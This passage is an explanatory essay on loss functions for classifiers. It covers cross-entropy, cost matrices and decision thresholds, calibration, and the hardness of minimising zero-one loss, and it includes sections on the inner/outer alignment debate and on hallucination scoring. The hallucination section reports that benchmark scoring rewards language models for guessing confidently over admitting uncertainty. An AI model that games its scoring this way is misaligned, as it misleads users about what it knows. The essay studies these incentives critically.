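# Loss functions as specifications of intent: zero-one loss, cross-entropy and label noise

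## What a loss function asks a model to do

A loss function is a formula that calculates a penalty from a model's answer and the answer stored in the data. Training a machine-learning model mostly means changing the model so that the average penalty falls. The idea goes back to Laplace, long before machine learning, and the statistician Abraham Wald reintroduced it in the middle of the twentieth century. The penalty is usually a sum of money in economics, while in classification it is applied for putting a case into the wrong class.

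The designer of a model uses the loss to specify which answers training should favor, so people often describe a loss as a statement of what the designer wants. That statement is never complete, so judging whether a loss was well chosen means identifying what it omits and whether the omission matters for the task.

### From scores to penalties

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take a mail filter with three classes: ordinary, advertising and fraud. For each message a neural network computes three scores, z_1, z_2 and z_3, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

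p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

Scores of 1.609, 1.099 and 0.693 have exponentials of 5, 3 and 2. These add up to 10, so the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The filter outputs the most probable class, which here is "ordinary".

The penalty depends on the recorded label, which is the answer stored in the data set for this message. Zero-one loss is 0 if the filter's answer matches the recorded label and 1 if it does not. Cross-entropy, also called log loss or negative log-likelihood, is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the filter gave to the recorded label y. The expected zero-one loss, 1 − p_y, is the chance of an error if the filter samples its answer from its own probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable class.

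| Recorded label | p_y | Zero-one loss | Expected zero-one loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Advertising | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.204 |
| Fraud | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.609 |

Zero-one loss depends only on which class gets the highest probability. If the filter had given "ordinary" a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each, the zero-one column would be the same. Cross-entropy would change a good deal, to 0.020 for an ordinary message and 4.605 for a fraudulent one.

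The average loss over the whole population of cases is the risk. For the mail filter, the population is all the messages it will ever meet, each kind counted as often as it turns up. With zero-one loss the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody has the whole population, so developers work with the empirical risk, the average over the n messages in the training set:

empirical risk = (1/n) × (sum of the losses on the n training messages)

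Suppose the filter gives each of ten training messages the probabilities 0.5 for ordinary, 0.3 for advertising and 0.2 for fraud, and the recorded labels are five ordinary, three advertising and two fraud. The filter answers "ordinary" every time and is wrong five times, so its error rate is 0.5. Its average cross-entropy is (5 × 0.693 + 3 × 1.204 + 2 × 1.609) / 10, or about 1.03. A low empirical risk does not guarantee a low risk, because a model can overfit, which means fitting peculiarities of its training messages that new messages do not share.

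Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number (parameter) in the network, and each slope gives the rate at which the empirical risk rises as that parameter increases. Training moves every parameter a little way against its slope and repeats this many times:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

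One step can be worked out by hand if the three scores are the parameters. If the recorded label is fraud, the slope of the cross-entropy for each score is that class's probability, minus 1 for the recorded class, which gives (0.5, 0.3, −0.8). With a step size of 1, the scores become 1.109, 0.799 and 1.493, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about (0.312, 0.229, 0.459). The filter's answer is now "fraud", and the cross-entropy has dropped from 1.609 to 0.780.

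### Where the designer's intent can go missing

A loss function can fail to express what its designer wants. The operator of the mail filter wants customers to keep their money and receive their mail. Zero-one loss assigns a loss of 1 both to delivering a fraudulent message as ordinary and to filing an advertisement under fraud, though the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Researchers sometimes work backwards, collecting and labelling a data set, solving the labelling problem, and only then defining the task so that a low error rate counts as success.

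The formula that training minimises can capture even less of the developers' intent than the loss they chose. Zero-one loss stays flat under small changes in the scores, so its gradient gives no direction to move in, and minimising it by other means is often computationally hard. Developers therefore train with a surrogate loss, which is an easier formula to minimise in place of the chosen one. Cross-entropy is the usual surrogate in classification, but a model with a lower cross-entropy doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

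The intended label is the answer that the designer would endorse, and the recorded label is the one in the data. Label noise is any difference between the two, such as when an annotator falls for a well-written fraud and records it as ordinary. The errors may be spread evenly across classes or concentrated in certain classes or difficult messages. Neither loss formula contains the intended label, so the scores in the hand-worked step above would have moved towards "fraud" by exactly the same amount if the message had been a harmless note from a relative, mislabelled as fraud.

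Someone choosing a loss can sensibly address these gaps in the order given, first deciding how serious each kind of mistake is, then finding a surrogate that gradient descent can optimize, and finally measuring how many labels are wrong and adjusting the loss or the data. Reversing the order is risky because nobody can tell whether a surrogate is good enough before knowing what it replaces.

### Does the loss come from the problem or from the solution?

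John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, noticed that his colleagues had two different ideas of where a loss comes from. In one view, the loss is part of the problem, because the task comes with a fixed penalty for each kind of error. Decision theory treats loss this way, and Langford preferred this view. In the other view, the loss is part of the solution, because the researcher picks a formula that makes the optimisation tractable, such as log loss or the hinge loss of support vector machines (an older family of classifiers). A suitable choice makes the optimisation problem convex, which means roughly that going downhill from any starting point leads to the lowest value.

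Langford compared the second habit to searching for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. His example was a prediction contest that one entrant lost because of a single case. The entrant had given the true outcome a very low probability, and log loss made the penalty enormous.

A filter that makes more errors can still have a lower cross-entropy. Suppose filter A gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 on 99 messages out of 100 and one in a million on the last, while filter B gives it 0.9 on 95 messages and 0.3 on the other five. A has an error rate of 1 percent and B has one of 5 percent. But A's average cross-entropy is about 0.24 and B's is about 0.16, so B ranks first on cross-entropy. More than half of A's total comes from its one mistake.

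Not all the readers who commented under Langford's post accepted this. One pointed out that log loss can come from the problem itself, for example when the task is to send data down a wire. The best code for an event with predicted probability p takes about −log2 p bits, so an event given a one-in-a-million chance takes about 20 bits to send when it happens. Log loss measures that length. The comments also included the example of snow forecasts in Pittsburgh, where a stated chance of 0 percent in winter seems to mean about one in ten. Anyone who wants 0 percent to mean "no chance at all" has a reason to favour log loss, since it puts an infinite penalty on a forecast of zero when snow then falls.

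Another reader argued that the loss minimised in training sometimes has to differ from the target, because a different formula can do better on unseen examples. For example, support vector machines look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which doesn't change the errors on the training data but does affect errors on new data. Langford answered that this concerns overfitting, which is separate in principle from the choice of loss. He also disagreed with the reader who raised theoretical work connecting convex surrogates to the error rate. Langford took the work to show basic limits on how much minimising a convenient surrogate can help, while the reader thought its guarantees were useful.

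The wire example seems right, and it means that the same formula can belong to the problem in one use and to the solution in another. Cross-entropy is the true cost for someone who pays by the bit, but for a mail operator who only counts messages in the wrong folder, it is a stand-in for that count. Langford said that he did not consider any particular loss always inappropriate. His distinction is still useful for asking, each time a loss is used, whether anyone outside the training run actually incurs the penalty.

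### Does a loss represent a goal at all?

A more radical objection comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Researchers in the field often divide the problem into outer and inner alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described outer alignment as matching the loss function to the human goals. Inner alignment concerns whether the objective the model learns to follow matches the loss used to train it.

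Alex Turner rejects this division in his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. According to a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked (CHAI, 2023), he is criticising a plan in which developers capture what they want very closely in a loss, train on that loss, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner thinks every step of this plan contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

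Part of his complaint is about language. He separates four things that people mean by "loss":

- the physical computation that runs during training;
- the mathematical function that this computation implements;
- a loss that "represents" or "is aligned with" some goal;
- an agent that "cares about" achieving low loss.

Turner would keep the physical and mathematical usages but drop the talk of representing a goal, and he asks people who speak of caring about loss to explain what they mean. If somebody claims to have a loss that is perfectly aligned with writing good novels, Turner does not know what to expect. The claim could mean that a model can reach a low loss only by writing a good novel, or that training on this loss produces a model that people can easily prompt for good novels.

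In his view, a loss works like a chisel. It affects a network only through the updates it supplies, and "your chisel doesn't also have to look like the statue". A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws in themselves, and gives the treat because of what the dog learns from it.

Turner's description of the mechanics is correct. In the hand-worked step, the filter received only the list (0.5, 0.3, −0.8), and those numbers do not refer to fraud or customers' money. Comparing a loss with the designer's wishes can still be useful, as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, argued in the comments on Turner's argument. The researcher wrote that it is often helpful to ask whether a model that behaves badly would receive a high loss. If it would, SGD should correct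 the behaviour given enough time, and the remaining worries are failures of optimisation and disasters that happen before the correction. Selecting a model for low loss across a broad range of training situations also gives some initial reason to expect low loss in other situations. The researcher agreed that it is good to think about what the updates do to a model, but wanted to see this approach produce better predictions about existing systems.

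Both ways of thinking are useful for the mail filter. If every fraudulent message in the training set came from the same web domain, a filter that had learned only to recognise that domain would have a very low training loss but would let through fraud from anywhere else. Asking whether this behaviour would receive a high loss shows that it would not, and the remedy is to add fraud from other domains to the training set. But someone has to suspect the shortcut before asking about it, and for that it helps to think, as Turner recommends, about what the updates could have taught the network. Turner's essay reports that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, likens the view that training optimises a network for low loss to Newtonian mechanics, and the view that follows each update to quantum mechanics, which is more faithful but harder to reason with.

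Even in a very small example, a reward can omit part of its designer's goal. In a related exchange, someone asked for a concrete case of a reward (a loss with its sign reversed) that captures what its designer wants. The answer was tic-tac-toe with +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins and 0 otherwise, for a designer who wants X to win in as few turns as possible. But the total is +1 whether X wins on its third move or its fifth, so faster wins earn no more unless the training procedure discounts later rewards.

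A loss is a specification only in a limited sense. Together with the recorded labels and a collection of cases, it ranks classifiers by their average penalty. The labels are included here because people who talk about finding the right loss are often thinking about the labels and hardly about the formula. A designer can compare the ranking with her own judgement, case by case. If she would rather run filter A but cross-entropy ranks filter B higher, the ranking is wrong for her purposes, however well cross-entropy works for training. The ranking does not determine what rule the top filter has learned, or how it will behave on messages unlike those in the collection.

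## Deciding what each kind of mistake costs

Before training starts, the operator of the mail filter needs to know whether the filter should give a single class or a set of probabilities, and how much harm each wrong answer would do. A loss function affects both, so it helps to begin with the answer that has the lowest average penalty under each loss.

### The best answer when the true probabilities are known

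Suppose many messages look identical to the filter. Half of them are ordinary, 30 percent are advertising and 20 percent are fraud. No filter can separate them, so the most anyone can know about any one of them is the true probabilities, q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Under zero-one loss, the filter must name a class. "Ordinary" is wrong 50 percent of the time, "advertising" 70 percent and "fraud" 80 percent, so the best answer is "ordinary", the most probable class. Statisticians call the rule of always choosing the most probable class the Bayes classifier. Its error rate here, 50 percent, is the lowest any classifier can reach on these messages.

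Cross-entropy and squared loss both depend on the whole list of probabilities p that the filter gives. The meteorologist Glenn Brier described squared loss, also called Brier loss, in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It adds up the squared differences between the filter's probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The table gives the average penalty for three answers to the same group of messages.

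| Filter's probabilities | Zero-one loss | Expected zero-one loss | Cross-entropy | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.030 | 0.62 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.263 | 0.76 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | infinite | 1.00 |

Zero-one loss is the same in all three rows because the filter ranks "ordinary" first each time. Expected zero-one loss falls as the filter exaggerates. Cross-entropy and the Brier loss are lowest in the first row, where the filter reports the true probabilities.

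This holds for any q. The average cross-entropy of an answer p exceeds that of the true probabilities by

gap = sum over k of q_k × ln(q_k / p_k)

The natural logarithm of a number x is never more than x − 1. The negative of the gap is the sum of q_k × ln(p_k / q_k), so it cannot exceed the sum of (p_k − q_k), which is zero because p and q each add up to one. The gap therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only if p equals q. For the Brier loss, the gap is the sum of the squares (p_k − q_k)², which is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 for the second row of the table.

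A loss is proper if its average is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if any other output gives a higher average, as with cross-entropy and the Brier loss. A model that minimised a strictly proper loss perfectly would also be calibrated, so 20 percent of the messages it gave a fraud probability of 0.2 would be fraud. Real networks only approach this, so it makes sense to check their calibration on fresh data.

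The two proper losses differ in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier loss can never exceed 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

### Equal penalties and the Google Photos case

A designer who adopts zero-one loss treats all mistakes as equally bad. In 2015 Google Photos, a service that labels users' pictures automatically, labelled a photograph of two Black people as gorillas. Neither Google nor its users would have agreed that all mistakes are equally bad, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the training had very likely given them all the same weight, so that confusing a person with a gorilla counted no more than confusing two similar breeds of terrier.

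Russell was inferring the loss from the outcome, and unequal costs might not have prevented the error. The training photographs may, for instance, have included too few dark-skinned people. But his point about the specification holds whatever the cause. With thousands of labels there are millions of possible confusions, and no designer can write down a cost for each in advance. Russell suggested that a system should allow for uncertainty about the costs, sometimes ask its designers which of two mistakes is worse, and decline to label some pictures.

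Russell (2022) makes the argument more generally in a later essay, *If We Succeed*. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. He sees very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games. He adds that if nobody can learn more about an uncertain objective, the designer can average over the possibilities and treat the average as the objective. The uncertainty makes a practical difference when more evidence can arrive later, because averaging throws away the chance to use it.

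Suppose that a fraud the mail filter misses costs either 20 or 178 times as much as a false alarm, and that the operator considers both figures equally likely. If she has to decide today, she can use the average, 99. If she could find out which is right by calling ten customers who lost money, she should call them and keep the system easy to adjust afterwards. Ease of adjustment will matter when choosing where to put the costs.

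### The cost matrix

A cost matrix is a table with one row for each answer the filter can give and one column for each class the message might truly belong to. The operator might fill it in like this:

| Filter's answer | Truly ordinary | Truly advertising | Truly fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Advertising | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Fraud | 10 | 1 | 0 |

An answer's expected cost is the sum of the costs in its row, each multiplied by the probability of its column. The filter should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. For the group of messages above, the expected cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.3 for "ordinary", 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 for "advertising", and 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.3 for "fraud". The filter should therefore quarantine these messages as fraud, although fraud is the least probable of the three classes.

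Charles Elkan set out the theory behind this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), where he explains that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. He also describes a check on the cost matrix. If the costs in one row are at least as high as those in another in every column, the best policy never needs the answer with the higher costs. An operator who finds such a row has either made a mistake in her costs or included a folder that serves no purpose.

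### Deriving the threshold

With two classes the whole calculation reduces to one number. Let p be the probability that a message is fraud, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive (a harmless message flagged). Delivering it has an expected cost of p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative (a fraud delivered). Flagging is at least as good when

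(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed fraud costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, and the filter should flag every message with a higher probability of fraud. Suppose 1,000 messages each have a 0.02 probability of fraud. Flagging them all produces, on average, 980 false alarms at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 980. Delivering them all lets through an average of 20 frauds at 99 each, for a total of 1,980.

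If correct decisions also have costs, the formula still works as long as c_FP and c_FN stand for the extra cost of each mistake over the correct decision. Multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change any decision. The operator therefore needs only the ratio of the two costs, which is often easier to agree on than the amounts.

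Software won't use this ratio unless somebody supplies it. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the library's two-class models apply a threshold of 0.5 by default, which is probably not the best choice.

The costs can also vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment of x dollars earns 2 percent of x, and approving a fraudulent one loses x. Setting the expected benefits of refusing and approving equal gives a threshold of

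(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 0.40, a $100 payment if it is above 0.15 and a $1,000 payment if it is above 0.04. No single pair of class costs can express this policy, but the bank can apply it without retraining its model if the model's probabilities are good.

### Mistakes in setting the costs

Elkan recommends working in benefits instead of costs, measured from the decision-maker's position before the decision, because people easily measure different costs from different starting points. He found this error in a well-known data set of German loan applicants, which the scikit-learn guide also uses as its example. The matrix supplied with the data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing an applicant leaves the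 bank's cash unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal, 1 and 0, should be equal.

He illustrates the problem with two groups of four customers. The first contains one customer of each type, and the bank earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a total of −4. In the second group, all four customers borrow and repay, for a total of +4. The true difference is 8, but the published matrix gives 6.

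The error does less harm to individual decisions than to accounts. Both ways of counting give the same difference between lending and refusing for each type of customer, so under either one the bank should lend when the probability of default is below one in six. But the totals are misleading when the bank compares groups with different shares of good borrowers. Someone who uses a cost matrix to report savings to management therefore needs to be more careful than someone who uses it only to set a threshold.

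A different mistake is to use the rarity of a class as a measure of its cost. Teaching slides from SLDS LMU, a statistical-learning group in Munich, give a cost matrix for data in which one class is rare. A false alarm costs 1, and a missed case costs the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. If one message in 100 is fraud, this ratio is 99 and the threshold is 0.01, as if the operator had judged a missed fraud to be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Such a matrix can be useful for giving a rare class more weight. But a calibrated probability already takes rarity into account, so the operator still has to decide whether a missed fraud is as harmful as 99 false alarms.

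### Putting the costs into training

The costs can enter during training or after it. The first option is to multiply the loss on each example by a weight for its class:

weighted cross-entropy = −w_y × ln p_y

*The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) proposes a version of cross-entropy in which developers enter real-world costs, such as financial ones, as weights. It also proposes judging classifiers by total real-world cost, which users can interpret more easily than accuracy.

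The weights change the best answer. On average the weighted loss is the sum of −w_k × q_k × ln p_k, which is ordinary cross-entropy with w_k × q_k in place of q_k. The best report is therefore

p_k = w_k × q_k / (sum over j of w_j × q_j)

With weights of 99 for fraud and 1 for everything else, a message with a true fraud probability of 0.01 should get an output of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99) = 0.5. In the ideal case, then, applying the usual threshold of 0.5 to this output gives the same decision as applying a threshold of 0.01 to the true probability.

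However, the weighted model's outputs can no longer be read directly as probabilities. An output of 0.5 now means a 1 percent chance of fraud. Dividing each output by its class weight and rescaling the results to sum to one recovers the probabilities.

Changing the mix of training examples has a similar effect to weighting them. For a learner that uses a threshold of 0.5, Elkan's formula multiplies the number of negative examples by t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold the designer wants. If t is 0.01, the designer keeps one harmless message in 99. Elkan advised against relying on this formula with the methods he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He argued that the mix had little effect on what these methods learned, except in the pruning step of decision trees, which could discard a rare class. He recommended training on the unaltered data and then computing the best decision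 from the model's probabilities.

### Chest X-rays, cats and maple trees

Neural networks learn differently from the methods Elkan analysed, so his advice needed a separate test. In *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on image classification. They trained one set of networks with class-weighted cross-entropy. They trained the other with ordinary cross-entropy, then adjusted its probabilities with the formula above. They judged both sets by the weighted loss, which only the first had been trained on.

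For the medical task they used a 121-layer network and 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label. They gave one disease at a time a weight 99 times that of every other class. They also ran a version that weighted each class by its rarity. For the second task they further trained a transformer, a type of network common in language and image models, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. They emphasised the hardest class in each, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. They repeated every training run five times and scaled the weights so that an untrained model predicting the class frequencies would have the same loss under both methods.

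The table shows averages over the five runs. Better results have lower weighted loss and higher classification utility, which counts each correct final answer by the weight of its class.

| Emphasis | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs afterwards | Utility, costs in training | Utility, costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
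| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Diseases weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons. The reduction was about 7 percent for pneumonia and 27 percent for cats. In every comparison except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with later adjustment had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. Without the adjustment to their probabilities, the unweighted pneumonia networks did worse than the weighted ones.

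The gains in final decisions were much smaller. Cardiomegaly and infiltration showed no difference to three decimal places, and the figure for cats rose by 0.001. Utility changes only when a prediction crosses from one class to another, so many improvements in the probabilities don't affect it. It is also a noisy measure here, since pneumonia made up 0.3 percent of the training images, and if its share of the test set was the same, the test set contained only about 55 cases. In these experiments, weighting during training didn't improve final decisions on average, but the results don't show that it seriously harmed them.

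### Why weighting might weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss. The loss determines how a model turns what it has learned into an answer, which they call choosing. It also determines which distinctions between images reduce the loss enough for training to pick them up, which they call learning. In their view, the weights handle choosing correctly but reduce how much the loss falls when the model learns a distinction.

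Suppose half the X-rays in a group have a pneumonia probability of 0.3 and half have 0.6, but the network cannot yet tell the halves apart, so its best report for all of them is the average, 0.45. Learning to separate them lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.688 to 0.642, a gain of 0.046. If the loss instead uses weights of 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for its absence, which keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 and the average weight at 1, the best reports for the two halves become 0.977 and 0.993. These are almost the same, so the gain from separating the halves falls to 0.002, and gradient descent has little signal for learning the difference.

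But at a threshold of 0.01, both halves lead to the same decision. If a doctor flags everything above 1 percent, confusing 30 percent with 60 percent doesn't change what she does. The distinctions that matter to her are near the threshold, where the weighted loss does reasonably well. If a group with an average probability of 0.01 divides into halves at 0.002 and 0.018, separating them gains about 0.0037 under ordinary cross-entropy and 0.0041 under the weighted version. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting raises the value of learning at extreme probabilities and could be the better choice where the early stages of learning are very easy.

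So the calculation alone doesn't explain why the weighted networks did worse on the weighted loss. A plausible explanation is that networks reuse what they learn. Features that separate 0.3 from 0.6 may also help with an image near 0.01, and a network may never develop them if the loss gives little reward for that separation. The experiments do not measure this directly. Earlier work by Caplin and Martin with Philip Marx, another of the four economists, supports the general idea. They found that changing the loss affects what an algorithm learns much as it would for a rational person for whom learning takes effort.

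Ordinary statistical noise is another possible explanation. With a weight of 99, the 0.3 percent of training images that show pneumonia carry about 23 percent of the total weight, so a few unusual images can greatly affect what the network learns. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from classical statistics, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that unweighted networks should then do better even without adjustment, which they did not find. That objection seems weak, because unadjusted probabilities estimate a different quantity, and even very precise ones would score badly on the weighted loss.

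The evidence also covers only two image tasks and mostly one cost ratio. The researchers took each run's best result on the test images, which somewhat inflates both methods' scores. An earlier study that treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question found only small differences. Autor and colleagues cite other researchers who concluded that including the costs in the final decision matters more than whether they are added during training or afterwards.

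For the mail operator, the practical case for adding costs after training is stronger than the case against weighting. She can change the threshold in a minute when she learns more about her customers' losses, use different thresholds for different customers, and still read the outputs as probabilities. But those probabilities must be accurate near her threshold, and at 0.01 a small absolute error is a large relative one. Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities that are too extreme.

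### When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer

A classifier can also decline to answer, so the designer has to decide what loss to assign to that. Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence.

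If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or for declining, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing is therefore better than declining whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 1 in 365, as when guessing a stranger's birthday. Developers who select or train models for high scores on such tests will end up with models that guess.

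Kalai and colleagues also explain statistically why errors arise when a model learns to predict text. The scoring explains why later training fails to remove them. Most of the popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose changing how these benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

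Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, chosen to match a confidence threshold t that the instructions state openly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Answering then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 60 percent chance earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. This is the same cost threshold as in the mail filter, because a loss of 3 and a gain of 1 give 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

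The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, the first guesses and gets 4 right, while the second gives no answer. Right-or-wrong scoring puts the first model ahead by 64 to 60. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the first model loses 108 points for its 36 errors and finishes at −44, while the second stays at 60.

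Some critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that companies would want the result. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation (2025) that users accustomed to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance, and that estimating uncertainty properly would make each answer more expensive to compute. This objection is stronger for casual chat than for medicine or finance, where a wrong answer does more harm. It also suggests that no single t will suit everyone. Stating the threshold in the instructions partly solves this, because a model could then learn to answer freely at t = 0.1 and cautiously at t = 0.9.

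The penalty works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that treats its answers as 90 percent certain when only 60 percent are right will keep answering at t = 0.75 and lose points. The penalty provides only a weak training signal to correct this, because the score depends on whether the model answered and not on how sure it was.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address this by asking the model for a number. During reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever earns a reward, their model gives an answer and also states its confidence c that the answer is right. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtract a Brier term:

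reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong one with a confidence of 0.1 earns only −0.01.

If the answer is right with probability p, the Brier term is smallest on average when the stated confidence c equals p, because the Brier loss is proper. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. When p = 0.6, the model earns 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.2 if it states a confidence of 1.

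Not every proper loss would work here. If the designers had used cross-entropy for the confidence term, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, even with perfectly accurate confidence. An answer that was certainly wrong, given with a confidence of zero, would score 0. Training could favour deliberately wrong answers over real attempts. The Brier term avoids this because its penalty is bounded and never exceeds the point given for a correct answer.

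In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the added term improved calibration without reducing accuracy, both on questions like those in training and on unfamiliar kinds. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. Damani and colleagues acknowledged that confidence on unfamiliar questions was still often inaccurate, so a developer would have to check it on the questions users ask. Where the stated confidence is accurate, the developer can leave how harmful a wrong answer is out of training and account for it when deciding which answers to show. For instance, the developer could show "I don't know" to a doctor whenever the stated confidence is below 0.95 and to someone playing a quiz only when it is below 0.3.

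## Why zero-one loss is hard to minimise directly

An operator who considers all mistakes equally bad wants the filter with the fewest errors, which is the one that minimises zero-one loss. Training on that loss directly is hard for two separate reasons. The loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and finding the classifier with the fewest errors can take too long with any method, whether or not it uses gradients.

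### No slope to follow

Suppose a two-class filter counts the suspicious links x in a message, computes the score w × x − 1, and flags the message as fraud if the score is positive. If a fraudulent message has two such links and the weight w is 0.49, the score is −0.02, so the filter misses the fraud and the zero-one loss is 1. Raising w to 0.495 brings the score to −0.01, but the loss is still 1. The loss drops to 0 once w exceeds 0.5, and it stays there for every larger w.

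The slope is therefore zero on both sides of 0.5, and at 0.5 the loss jumps and has no slope. Gradient descent multiplies the step size by zero and leaves w unchanged, although an increase of 0.011 would correct the mistake. The slope would also be zero at w = −30, so it doesn't indicate how close the filter is to the right answer. If the filter converts its score into a probability with the two-class softmax, the slope of the cross-entropy at w = 0.49 is about −1.01, so gradient descent raises w.

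Averaging over more messages doesn't remove the flat stretches. With 1,000 messages, the error rate can only change in steps of 0.001, and it is flat between them. He and Little (2023) also note in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* that the loss is not convex, so a method that could cross the flat stretches might still stop before reaching the lowest one.

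The flatness of zero-one loss only rules out methods that rely on its gradient. A developer could instead try random changes to the weights and keep those that reduce the number of errors, or use the geometry of the data. Whether any such method can be fast is a question for complexity theory.

### From linear programming to NP-hardness

Theorists have mostly studied this question for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary. A halfspace multiplies each of n features by a weight, adds up the results and answers "fraud" if the total exceeds a threshold t. Let the label y be +1 for fraud and −1 for anything else. Each training example then gives one inequality:

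y × (w_1 × x_1 + ... + w_n × x_n − t) ≥ 1

If some halfspace fits every label, we can find one with linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear inequalities. This takes polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data.

If no halfspace fits every label, the solver has to choose which inequalities to give up. With 1,000 messages and 10 errors, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. A clever method might avoid trying them all, but there is strong evidence that no method is fast on every data set. The evidence involves NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, a conjecture written P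 ≠ NP.

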